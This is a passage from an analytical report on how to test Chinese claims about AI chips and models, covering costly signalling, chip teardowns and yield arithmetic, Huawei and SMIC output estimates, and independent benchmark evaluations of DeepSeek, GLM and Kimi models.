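Spence also described how sellers can show quality through what he called a contingent contract, whose terms depend on how the product performs once the buyer has it. A chipmaker can promise refunds for chips that fail or accept penalties for late delivery, which will be cheap for a company that can deliver and ruinous for one that can't. Signed supply contracts with such terms would be better evidence than any announcement, but companies seldom publish them.

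Demonstrations also have limits. A speaker who cannot lie can still choose what to show, so one excellent chip establishes the best a factory can do, not its average. Capable speakers may also not want to show anything, because a display can teach rivals how to catch up or invite tighter export controls. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says that states decide whether to reveal a capability, how to reveal it, and through which channels. *Too cool for school* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) gives another reason for restraint. When observers have some other, imperfect information about quality, middling senders may advertise to distinguish themselves from weak ones, while the strongest do not.

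### Three Chinese acts

Chinese companies and officials have launched chips, published schedules of future chips, and stopped Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's. Each act required a greater sacrifice than the one before but gives outsiders less evidence about the quality of Chinese chips.

**Launching a chip.** Huawei needed a processor to sell the Mate 60 Pro, so using the launch to impress Washington cost it very little extra. The launch was still good evidence of ability, because Huawei sold the phone to the public and any rival could take one apart. It showed that Chinese industry could make such a processor in commercial quantities. It did not show the yield, the cost of each chip or whether the state was absorbing losses, which a rival would need to know to estimate how many AI chips the same factories could make. A launch at which executives only show slides gives rivals no product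 to examine.

**Publishing a roadmap.** Huawei has also published release dates for its Ascend AI processors. Dates commit a company a little, since customers and officials will notice if it misses them. They may also reduce current sales, because customers who know a better chip is coming may wait for it. A company confident of its schedule can accept this more easily. But the penalty for lateness is mild for Huawei, because Chinese buyers cut off from Nvidia have few alternatives. The roadmap is therefore fair evidence of what Huawei is trying to do and probably of what its engineers have told its executives. It doesn't show whether any factory can make the chips in volume.

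**Barring firms from buying Nvidia chips.** In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This was the most costly of the three acts, but it doesn't follow that Beijing was very sure of its own chips, because the ban may not meet the separating condition. Suppose that guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a home market and persuading Washington that its controls are futile are together worth 10 to Beijing. If the ban costs 3 when domestic chips are nearly as good as the forbidden ones and 8 when they are much worse, Beijing will impose it in both cases. An observer would then learn that Beijing values self-sufficiency highly, but not how good its chips are.

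If anything, the ban is weak evidence against the quality of the domestic chips. Companies that thought they were as good as Nvidia's would not have needed an order. The companies may have had other reasons for preferring Nvidia, such as years of software written for its products, but their preference is still the informed opinion of people who would have to use the alternative. CSET considers matching words and actions from government and companies a powerful source of costly signals. Here the government and the companies wanted different things.

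Several motives fit the ban equally well. Beijing may be determined to end its dependence whatever the consequences. It may be protecting a young industry from a stronger foreign competitor, as many governments have done without trying to send a message. It may fear that Washington could spy through American chips or switch them off, or it may be holding out for better ones. The companies also bear most of the burden, in slower chips and delayed products, which makes it easier for officials to stay resolute.

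Beijing gives up more by refusing Nvidia's chips now than it did in 2025, so whether it keeps the ban is a better test of its resolve than the ban itself. In 2025 it was refusing chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, so it gave up less than the gap between Nvidia's best chips and Huawei's best would suggest. By November 2026 the much stronger H200 was available under licence, and new American limits on renting computing power abroad were closing off one way for Chinese firms to cope with a ban. If Beijing keeps refusing the H200, that will be stronger evidence of its resolve than anything it did in 2025. If it quietly lets a few favoured firms buy the chip, that will suggest a shortage at home, or that Beijing was bargaining all along.

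### How receivers respond

The theory assumes that receivers work out what a signal cost and draw the right conclusion. *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (Quek 2016) tested this in three controlled experiments. Quek assigned some participants a high resolve to carry out a threat and others a low one, and let them decide whether to pay for a costly threat. Those with high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to give way to a costly threat than to a free one. Free threats worked surprisingly well, deterring 51 percent of receivers in a game played over the Internet and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) describes a survey experiment in which the scale of a military mobilisation made no significant difference to how credible people found a threat. A government may therefore incur high costs to send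 a signal that has little effect on its rival.

Quek's later experiments compared all four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

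| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk costs and tied hands, a high cost made the threat more believable than no cost did, but a low cost did not. Quek suggests that a half-hearted payment may reveal a lack of resolve. For installment costs, even the difference between a high cost and no cost could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the high and low levels. He conjectures that people find a threat reasonable if the state making it can recover its money by carrying it out.

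The four versions describe the same situation when no cost is at stake, yet their ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread is wider than the gain from a high cost in every version except the reducible one, so the wording of the question mattered about as much as the cost. The participants were members of the public judging a war threat between imaginary countries. Quek cites a 2018 study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Jonathan Renshon and Joshua Kertzer in which elite participants responded to costly signals much as the public did, which is somewhat reassuring. No comparable experiment has asked people to judge a claim about chips or AI models, where the right response would often be to ask for a sample.

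A gesture that takes effort can also win unearned trust. In an experiment by Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, recipients trusted promises more often when the sender had put more effort into making them, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, the recipients did not believe that the harder promises were more reliable. If officials behave the same way, an elaborate launch could sway them more than they would admit.

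Receivers also differ in how they respond to costly signals. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed Americans further apart.

People can split over the Nvidia ban in the same way. An official in Washington who already thinks export controls have failed can take it as proof that China no longer needs American chips. A colleague who thinks the controls are working can reply that Beijing had to order its own companies to stop buying those chips. Both arguments are reasonable, and a bigger sacrifice by Beijing would probably make each official surer of his view. A count of the working AI chips that Chinese factories produce would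 have a better chance of changing their minds, because they disagree about China's ability to replace American chips.

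## Test chip claims against physical evidence

An outsider can learn a lot about Chinese chips without relying on Chinese sources, because a company that makes chips in quantity has to sell or install them, and a laboratory can buy one and open it. An analyst should check whether the product exists, who made the chip, which process node and machines they used, what yield and volume they achieved, who supplied the memory, and who buys the product. These checks get harder in roughly that order. A photograph can establish that a product exists, but nobody can determine the yield by examining a finished chip.

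### Does the product exist?

In June 2023 Rear Admiral Habibollah Sayyari presented a circuit board at an Iranian naval university in Nowshahr. Iranian media described it as the first product of a "quantum processing algorithm" that would help counter deceptive navigation signals at sea, and foreign reporters called it a quantum processor. People who studied the photographs soon recognised it as a ZedBoard, a development kit with an ordinary programmable chip, which the American company Digilent sells for several hundred dollars. The board was not a quantum processor, but Iranian engineers may still have written an algorithm to run on it, which is all that Iranian media strictly claimed.

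A newly announced chip may not be available to photograph. The Chinese technology company Alibaba unveiled the Zhenwu V900 on September 22, 2026. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that the V900 has more computing performance than any other Chinese AI chip and about three times that of its predecessor, the M890. Mass production and sales are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027, so outsiders could not buy a V900 to test the claim when it was announced.

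The published specifications do not show that the V900 is China's most powerful AI chip either. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China's most powerful AI chip* (2026) gives 216 gigabytes of memory and a link to other chips that carries 1,200 gigabytes a second, but not the number of calculations per second. Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, could not find even a theoretical figure. "Three times the M890" is a poor substitute, because a chip's speed depends on how precise the numbers are. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion calculations a second with 4-bit numbers but only 1 quadrillion with 8-bit ones, according to Epoch AI. A company that tested its new chip at 4 bits and its old one at 8 could therefore double its apparent progress.

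A good speed figure does not show that a company can produce the chip in large quantities. Blablová and Rahman list the BR100, which the Chinese firm Biren released in 2022, at 1,024 trillion calculations a second, slightly above Nvidia's H100. Biren depended on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to manufacture it. American export restrictions cut off that supply, and the BR100 never went into mass production.

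### Opening the Mate 60 Pro

To find out who made a chip, engineers strip off its package and photograph the die, the piece of silicon inside. They then slice the die and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. Each manufacturer's processes have characteristic dimensions, so the measurements can identify the maker and the process.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro was a good candidate for a physical check. It appeared in August 2023, during Gina Raimondo's visit to China, and neither Huawei nor the manufacturer of its processor, the Kirin 9000s, published much about the chip. Defense One's *Size isn't everything* reports that the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights and Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, verified that the chip has 7 nm circuits. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of processors, made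 it with stockpiled DUV machines.

The teardown could not show the yield, since a working die looks the same whether or not its neighbours on the wafer worked. Zhang thought 40 percent or fewer of SMIC's chips might be usable, while TSMC generally got more than 90 percent at 7 nm. The phone's price did not reveal the yield either, since subsidies could hide the cost of the failures. One phone also could not establish how many chips SMIC was making. SMIC had started making 14 nm chips in Shanghai in late 2019, but volumes were so small that it later stopped reporting their share of revenue.

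Later evidence was more favourable to SMIC. Huawei released two more phone processors on the same process, which it would be unlikely to have done if the production line were only a token one. By early 2025 the yield on Huawei's phone chips was between 50 and 70 percent, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which relies heavily on unnamed industry sources.

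CSIS also dates SMIC's first 7 nm production to July 2021, more than a year before Washington imposed broad controls on chipmaking tools, so commentators who took the phone as proof that those controls had failed were mistaken. The phone also couldn't show whether the controls would stop SMIC from making such chips cheaply and in large numbers, which was still an open question.

### What the Kirin 9030 added

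People speculated for months about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm with Huawei's next important processor, the Kirin 9030. That December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) showed that SMIC had made the chip with a new process called N+3, an improved version of its 7 nm technology that was still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list two months earlier, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*, but a government can hardly stop a foreign laboratory from getting a phone that is on general sale.

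A second laboratory reached much the same conclusion in June 2026. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3, against 108 million for TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process. The agreement is more convincing because their employer, SemiAnalysis, competes with TechInsights, disparages it in the same article and would have gained from finding a mistake.

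The title of the SemiAnalysis article refers to a true but misleading comparison. The finest wires on SMIC's N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, while those in Intel's newest laptop chips are 36 nm apart. A press officer could accurately announce that SMIC had beaten Intel on this measure. But the comparison covers only one layer of wiring, and the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier.

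The measurements also give clues about which machines made the chip. Wires 32.5 nm apart are too close for DUV lithography with double patterning. The engineers infer that SMIC used quadruple patterning, in which a factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides, removes the original lines and repeats the coating step, leaving four lines for each one printed. STEEL Team and colleagues caution that their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but can't show the wavelength of the light, so the conclusion that SMIC used DUV also depends on knowing that it has no EUV machines. A cross-section is even less likely to show whether a DUV machine was Dutch or Chinese, so teardowns may not reveal when machines like Aishengna's enter production.

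TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks that SMIC used. The mask count helps analysts estimate the cost of each wafer, because every extra mask means another exposure.

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, shows how a physical check can confirm part of a claim. Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claimed 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre on the same process node. LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a processor's circuits between stacked dies, which shortens the wires. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) that the analysis group Kurnal Insights published photographs of two stacked dies, each about 121 square millimetres, on September 30, 2026.

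The photographs confirm the stacking, but Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre counts both layers. That is an average of 119 million per layer, fewer than the 155 million Huawei gives for the single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro, so the gain came from using more silicon. IT之家 describes one die as computing logic and the other as memory. If that is right, the design looks closer to the memory stacking that the American company AMD already uses than to splitting the logic itself. Checking Huawei's claimed power savings of 41 to 66 percent requires tests on a running phone.

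### From wafers to working chips

The number of whole dies that fit on a wafer is approximately

πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

where r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The die in Huawei's Ascend 910B measures about 665 square millimetres, so the formula gives 106 − 26, or 80 dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI processor in 2025, contains two of them.

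The two dies must then survive packaging, which joins them to each other and to their memory. CSIS estimates the survival rate at about 75 percent.

| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Two-die processors | Left after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 40% | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 18 |
| 90% | 72 | 36 | 27 |

Sources disagreed about which row applied to SMIC in early 2025. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 percent. CSIS cited industry sources who put it at 20 percent and suspected that the Financial Times figure included chips that worked at reduced speed.

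Phone chip yields offer a rough way to choose between the two figures. If defects fall randomly, yield is about e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is defects per unit area, so it falls steeply as dies get larger. A yield of 20 percent on a 665 square millimetre die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate a 140 square millimetre phone chip would yield 71 percent. If the large die yielded 40 percent, the phone chip would yield 82 percent. Reported phone chip yields were 50 to 70 percent, which fits the lower figure better, although the model is crude and both reports come from anonymous sources.

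The same arithmetic explains why N+3 suits phones. At that defect rate, about 320 of the roughly 450 Kirin 9030-sized dies on a wafer would work, compared with 16 of the large AI dies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre chips, because the process was new and DUV's limits would keep yields low on large dies.

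Huawei has since partly worked around this. Epoch AI says the Ascend 950, which went into mass production early in 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably to improve the yield. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 38 percent of such dies would work, and a wafer would provide 27 processors before packaging, compared with 8 for the older design. Each processor has 40 percent less silicon than the older one, but the wafer provides about twice as much working silicon.

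Epoch AI also says SMIC makes these dies on N+3, the process TechInsights judged unsuitable. Both may be right, since TechInsights was predicting commercial failure and acknowledged that China might continue anyway. The defect rate on N+3 could be higher than the one assumed here, which comes from SMIC's older process.

### Testing an output claim

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, Huawei would have had to assemble about 267,000 to allow for packaging failures, using 533,000 good dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have needed about 33,000 wafers. It was then processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, or 240,000 a year, so making the number of chips in Kessler's estimate would have taken only 14 percent of that capacity.

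CSIS had already reported that Huawei had supplemented its supply from SMIC with more than 2 million Ascend dies obtained from TSMC through shell companies, and had stockpiled memory for at least a year's production. Those dies were enough for about 750,000 finished 910Cs without any wafers made in China. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025, four times Kessler's limit. Kessler spoke of production capacity and may have counted only the dies that Chinese factories could make. His figure could then have been defensible, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know how many AI chips China would have.

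Chinese output claims need the same care. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm relaying a Chinese trade publication, reports that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and to raise Ascend capacity to 1.6 million units. *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a Particle.news summary of other outlets' reporting, attributes the 1.6 million figure to Bloomberg but gives it in dies. At two dies per processor, that would make at most 800,000 processors, half the capacity TrendForce reports. An analyst needs the original report before using either figure.

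If the larger version is correct and the other million processors are 950s, the 910Cs would take 100,000 wafers and the 950s about 50,000, assuming 75 percent survive packaging. That total is a quarter of what SMIC would produce in a year at 50,000 wafers a month, the rate it was aiming for by the end of 2025. At its old rate, SMIC would have room left for only about 24 million phone chips, assuming 60 percent of them worked. The plan is therefore feasible if SMIC expanded, but it would seriously strain Huawei's phone business if SMIC did not.

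### Whose memory

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. A wafer count leaves this out, and Epoch AI regards it as Huawei's main constraint. Its estimate for 2026 comes to 1.5 million processors:

| Processor | Units | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
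| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese firms CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

About a third of Epoch AI's total depends on foreign memory. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, but the two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

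A teardown of the 910C supports the general picture. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that the chip contained a TSMC die and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both memory companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US restrictions of 2020. Counting every 910C as Chinese-made would have overestimated China's chip manufacturing, but not its stock of usable processors.

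One sample may not represent a product line. When STEEL Team and colleagues opened several phones of the model above the Mate 80 Pro, they found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others. A laboratory that bought only one phone could have reported either that Huawei had replaced Samsung as a supplier or that it still depended on Samsung.

Even an accurate count of processors is a poor measure of computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million processors would be a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. But by rated speed, Huawei's processors equal 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100s and Nvidia's equal 23 million, so Huawei would supply less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

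### Roadmaps and buyers

On September 17, 2026, Huawei announced new computing clusters and said it would release the Ascend 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (ABC News, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, as saying that the timing, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, showed Beijing's confidence. *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* (Chan, 2026) also mentions the visit in its report on Alibaba's V900. But both companies made their announcements at their annual conferences, which is enough to explain the dates.

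Laboratories cannot yet examine a chip due in 2028, but analysts can compare Huawei's roadmap with what SMIC can make. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each processor. If Huawei doubles the silicon in a processor, each wafer will produce half as many processors, and probably fewer still if the dies are larger. Huawei could therefore meet every date on its roadmap while shipping fewer processors.

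Analysts can check claims about chip volume against buyers' records. In November 2026 the state newspaper Global Times pointed to a tender by China Telecom, a state-owned operator, for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, with contracts for up to five suppliers. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) argues that the most reliable test of Chinese technology is which products companies buy and how well those products work. That is a sensible standard, and foreign analysts should read the purchase records.

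By that standard, the tender is evidence of demand, but it does not yet show who will supply the servers, which chips they will contain or whether they will arrive on time. If each server holds eight AI processors, a common arrangement, the order comes to about 42,000 processors, or 3 percent of Huawei's estimated output for the year. Because China Telecom is state-owned, its award notice will be weaker evidence of quality than a repeat order from a private company that could have bought Nvidia's chips.

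Global Times also cites 2,000 processors from the Chinese firm Moore Threads running near full capacity in Wuxi, and calls it "absurd" to suppose that smuggled American chips could power an industry as large as China's. The Wuxi installation is tiny by industry standards. Chinese firms also bought Nvidia chips legally, and Huawei built many of its own processors around TSMC dies, so critics don't need to show that smugglers supply the whole industry.

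### What outside checks miss

Stockpiles can make a country look more self-sufficient than it is, and hidden production can make it look less so. SMIC's expansion involved both. In late 2024, SMIC had enough lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools after assuring the American sellers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. According to CSIS, those tools and others from a Huawei factory reached SMIC's 7 nm plant by early 2025. Anyone who estimated SMIC's capacity from its own purchases would have missed them.

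STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on government orders. A teardown of a chip Hua Hong made on N+3 would show the same dimensions as SMIC's own N+3 chips, so an analyst could easily attribute it to SMIC and leave Hua Hong's wafers out of the count.

Analysts have no chips to tear down when a machine, such as the EUV prototype in Shenzhen, has not yet made a saleable one. Smuggled processors are hard to count, even for inspectors with access to a data centre. CSIS cites an investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

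Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will have used up its stockpile of foreign dies and memory by the end of 2026. If that is right and Ascend production keeps rising in 2027, Huawei must be getting its memory from either Chinese factories or smugglers. Opening a few processors with 2027 date codes should show which.

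## Test model claims against independent evaluation

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and test its ability. A laboratory can open a phone to learn who made its chip, but a model's weights don't reveal which chips the developer trained it on, what the training cost or whose data went into it. Chinese developers often release "open-weight" models, whose weights are public, so outsiders can check much of what they claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models.

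Developers make most claims about models, and these become state claims when officials or state media adopt them. One announcement often combines several claims that need different checks:

| Claim | Check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Score ("level with the best American model") | Run the model on questions its developer has never seen | Ability on untested tasks |
| Cost ("trained for $5 million") | List the expenses the figure covers | Subsidies and losses |
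| Hardware ("trained on Chinese chips") | Ask which phase of training; compare the job with the chips' limits | Whether other chips helped |
| Independence ("we developed it ourselves") | See whether others can reproduce the published methods | How much the model learned from foreign models |

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

In April 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory owned by a hedge fund, released an open-weight model called V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results showed it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But on May 1 the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), reported that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

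CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
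| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition maths | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek's report did not feature the three benchmarks at the top of the table. On those three, V4 averages 41 percent and GPT-5.5 averages 76 percent. On the other six, V4 averages 88 percent and GPT-5.5 averages 92 percent. A writer could truthfully report a gap of 35 points or 4 points, depending on the benchmarks chosen.

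One reason for the difference is that competition questions and answers circulate online, so a model may have been trained on them. CAISI built PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which wrote ARC-AGI-2, has shared the version CAISI used with only a few outsiders. Another reason is that when every model scores above 90 percent on a test, the better one has little room to pull ahead.

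To turn scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

CAISI then estimates the values for each model's ability and each task's difficulty that best explain the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 93 percent.

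CAISI then plotted the scores of each country's best public models by release date, drew a trend line through each set, and measured how much earlier the American line reached a given score. The measured lag therefore depends on how fast American models were improving. If GPT-5 was about as capable as V4, American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight months before GPT-5.5. At half that pace, the same gap in ability would have meant a lag of sixteen months.

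CAISI estimates the statistical error on V4's score at 28 points either way, or about half a month at that pace. The choice of tests matters far more. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark of the nine, so it may have counted for as much as all the maths benchmarks combined.

### Objections to the eight months

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench's tasks to see whether they favour American models, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. CAISI has promised a fuller description. V4 also trailed on ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation wrote, and this partly eases the concern about bias. CAISI ran every model inside the same simple agent program with the same limit on text, which could lower the scores of models tuned for a different program.

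The evaluator also has a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of its first DeepSeek tests that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The centre has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence". Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

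This is a good reason to check CAISI's figures, but its conduct counts in its favour. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It has also published findings that Lutnick would not have wanted. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less to use than a comparable DeepSeek model, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American match on five of seven benchmarks. Since DeepSeek publishes its weights, Chinese researchers can rerun the seven public benchmarks and expose any error.

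### Why another honest measure gives 2.7 percent

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead in March 2026 at only 2.7 percent. Its source was Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Weaker models also answer many of the users' questions well, whereas CAISI's hardest tasks require a model to work through many steps alone.

The percentage is also misleading because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Scores were then around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means the leading model would win about 56 percent of votes against its rival. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave all such predictions unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6 percent. The same calculation on CAISI's scale would put V4 37 percent behind GPT-5.5, a figure no more meaningful than Stanford's.

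Combining percentages from different measures also creates false trends. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent. Adding Stanford's March figure to this series would make the gap appear to have more than tripled between March and May, then shrunk by two thirds by October.

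### Later evaluations

CAISI's next full test suggested a shorter lag. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. But CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 did badly, and added a new hacking test, so some of the apparent gain since May could come from the change of tests.

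Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. V4 showed the same pattern, so a fair rule of thumb is that outside tests are more likely to confirm a Chinese developer's claim to lead other open-weight models than its claim to match the latest American ones.

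In July, Moonshot AI of Beijing released Kimi K3. It trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lags the U.S. by six to eight months.

A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a very different result. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that tested exploiting flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in about 20. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026) reports that David Sacks,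 an adviser to President Trump, cited the assessment as proof that the panic over Kimi should stop. The testers had called their work preliminary and had examined only hacking, so it does not contradict the general index, and Sacks could not fairly use it to settle who leads overall.

British participation makes the finding harder to dismiss as American advocacy, and UK AISI has also run its own hacking tests on V4 and GLM-5.2. The newest model in the American series of evaluations is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. It appears in the news list of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Analysts should start from the latest entry there, because a lag measured in May is between models that both countries have since replaced.

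### What the $5 million paid for

In January 2025, reports that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $5 million helped to cut Nvidia's market value by more than $600 billion in a day. The $5 million figure comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, a model released the month before, not from its paper on R1, the model that drew the attention. As CSIS explains, the V3 paper reported 2,788,000 hours of Nvidia H800 chip use, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 of the chips, so the run lasted about 57 days.

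The sum covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said in its paper that it excluded earlier research and experiments, but most headlines omitted this. The sum also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that a figure for the final run is useful for judging efficiency but very unhelpful for estimating what a model really cost.

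Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) suggest in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that, for a model more recent than V3, the final training run may use a fifth or less of a programme's computing. By that ratio, V3 would have needed at least $28 million of computing at rental prices, compared with $5.6 million for its final run. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent $1.63 billion on servers, which also did other work and remained useful for later models. The $5.6 million figure is suitable for comparing training methods, but an official estimating the cost of building a laboratory like DeepSeek should start closer to $1 billion.

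Prices for users need the same care, because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. CAISI therefore compared the cost of finished tasks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model it found that was about as good as V4 and did not charge much more per token. Depending on the benchmark, V4 cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini. The price advantage of Chinese models over frontier American ones can be small. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task cost $0.94 on average with China's Kimi K3, $1.04 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 with Opus 4.8.

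### Which phase used Chinese chips

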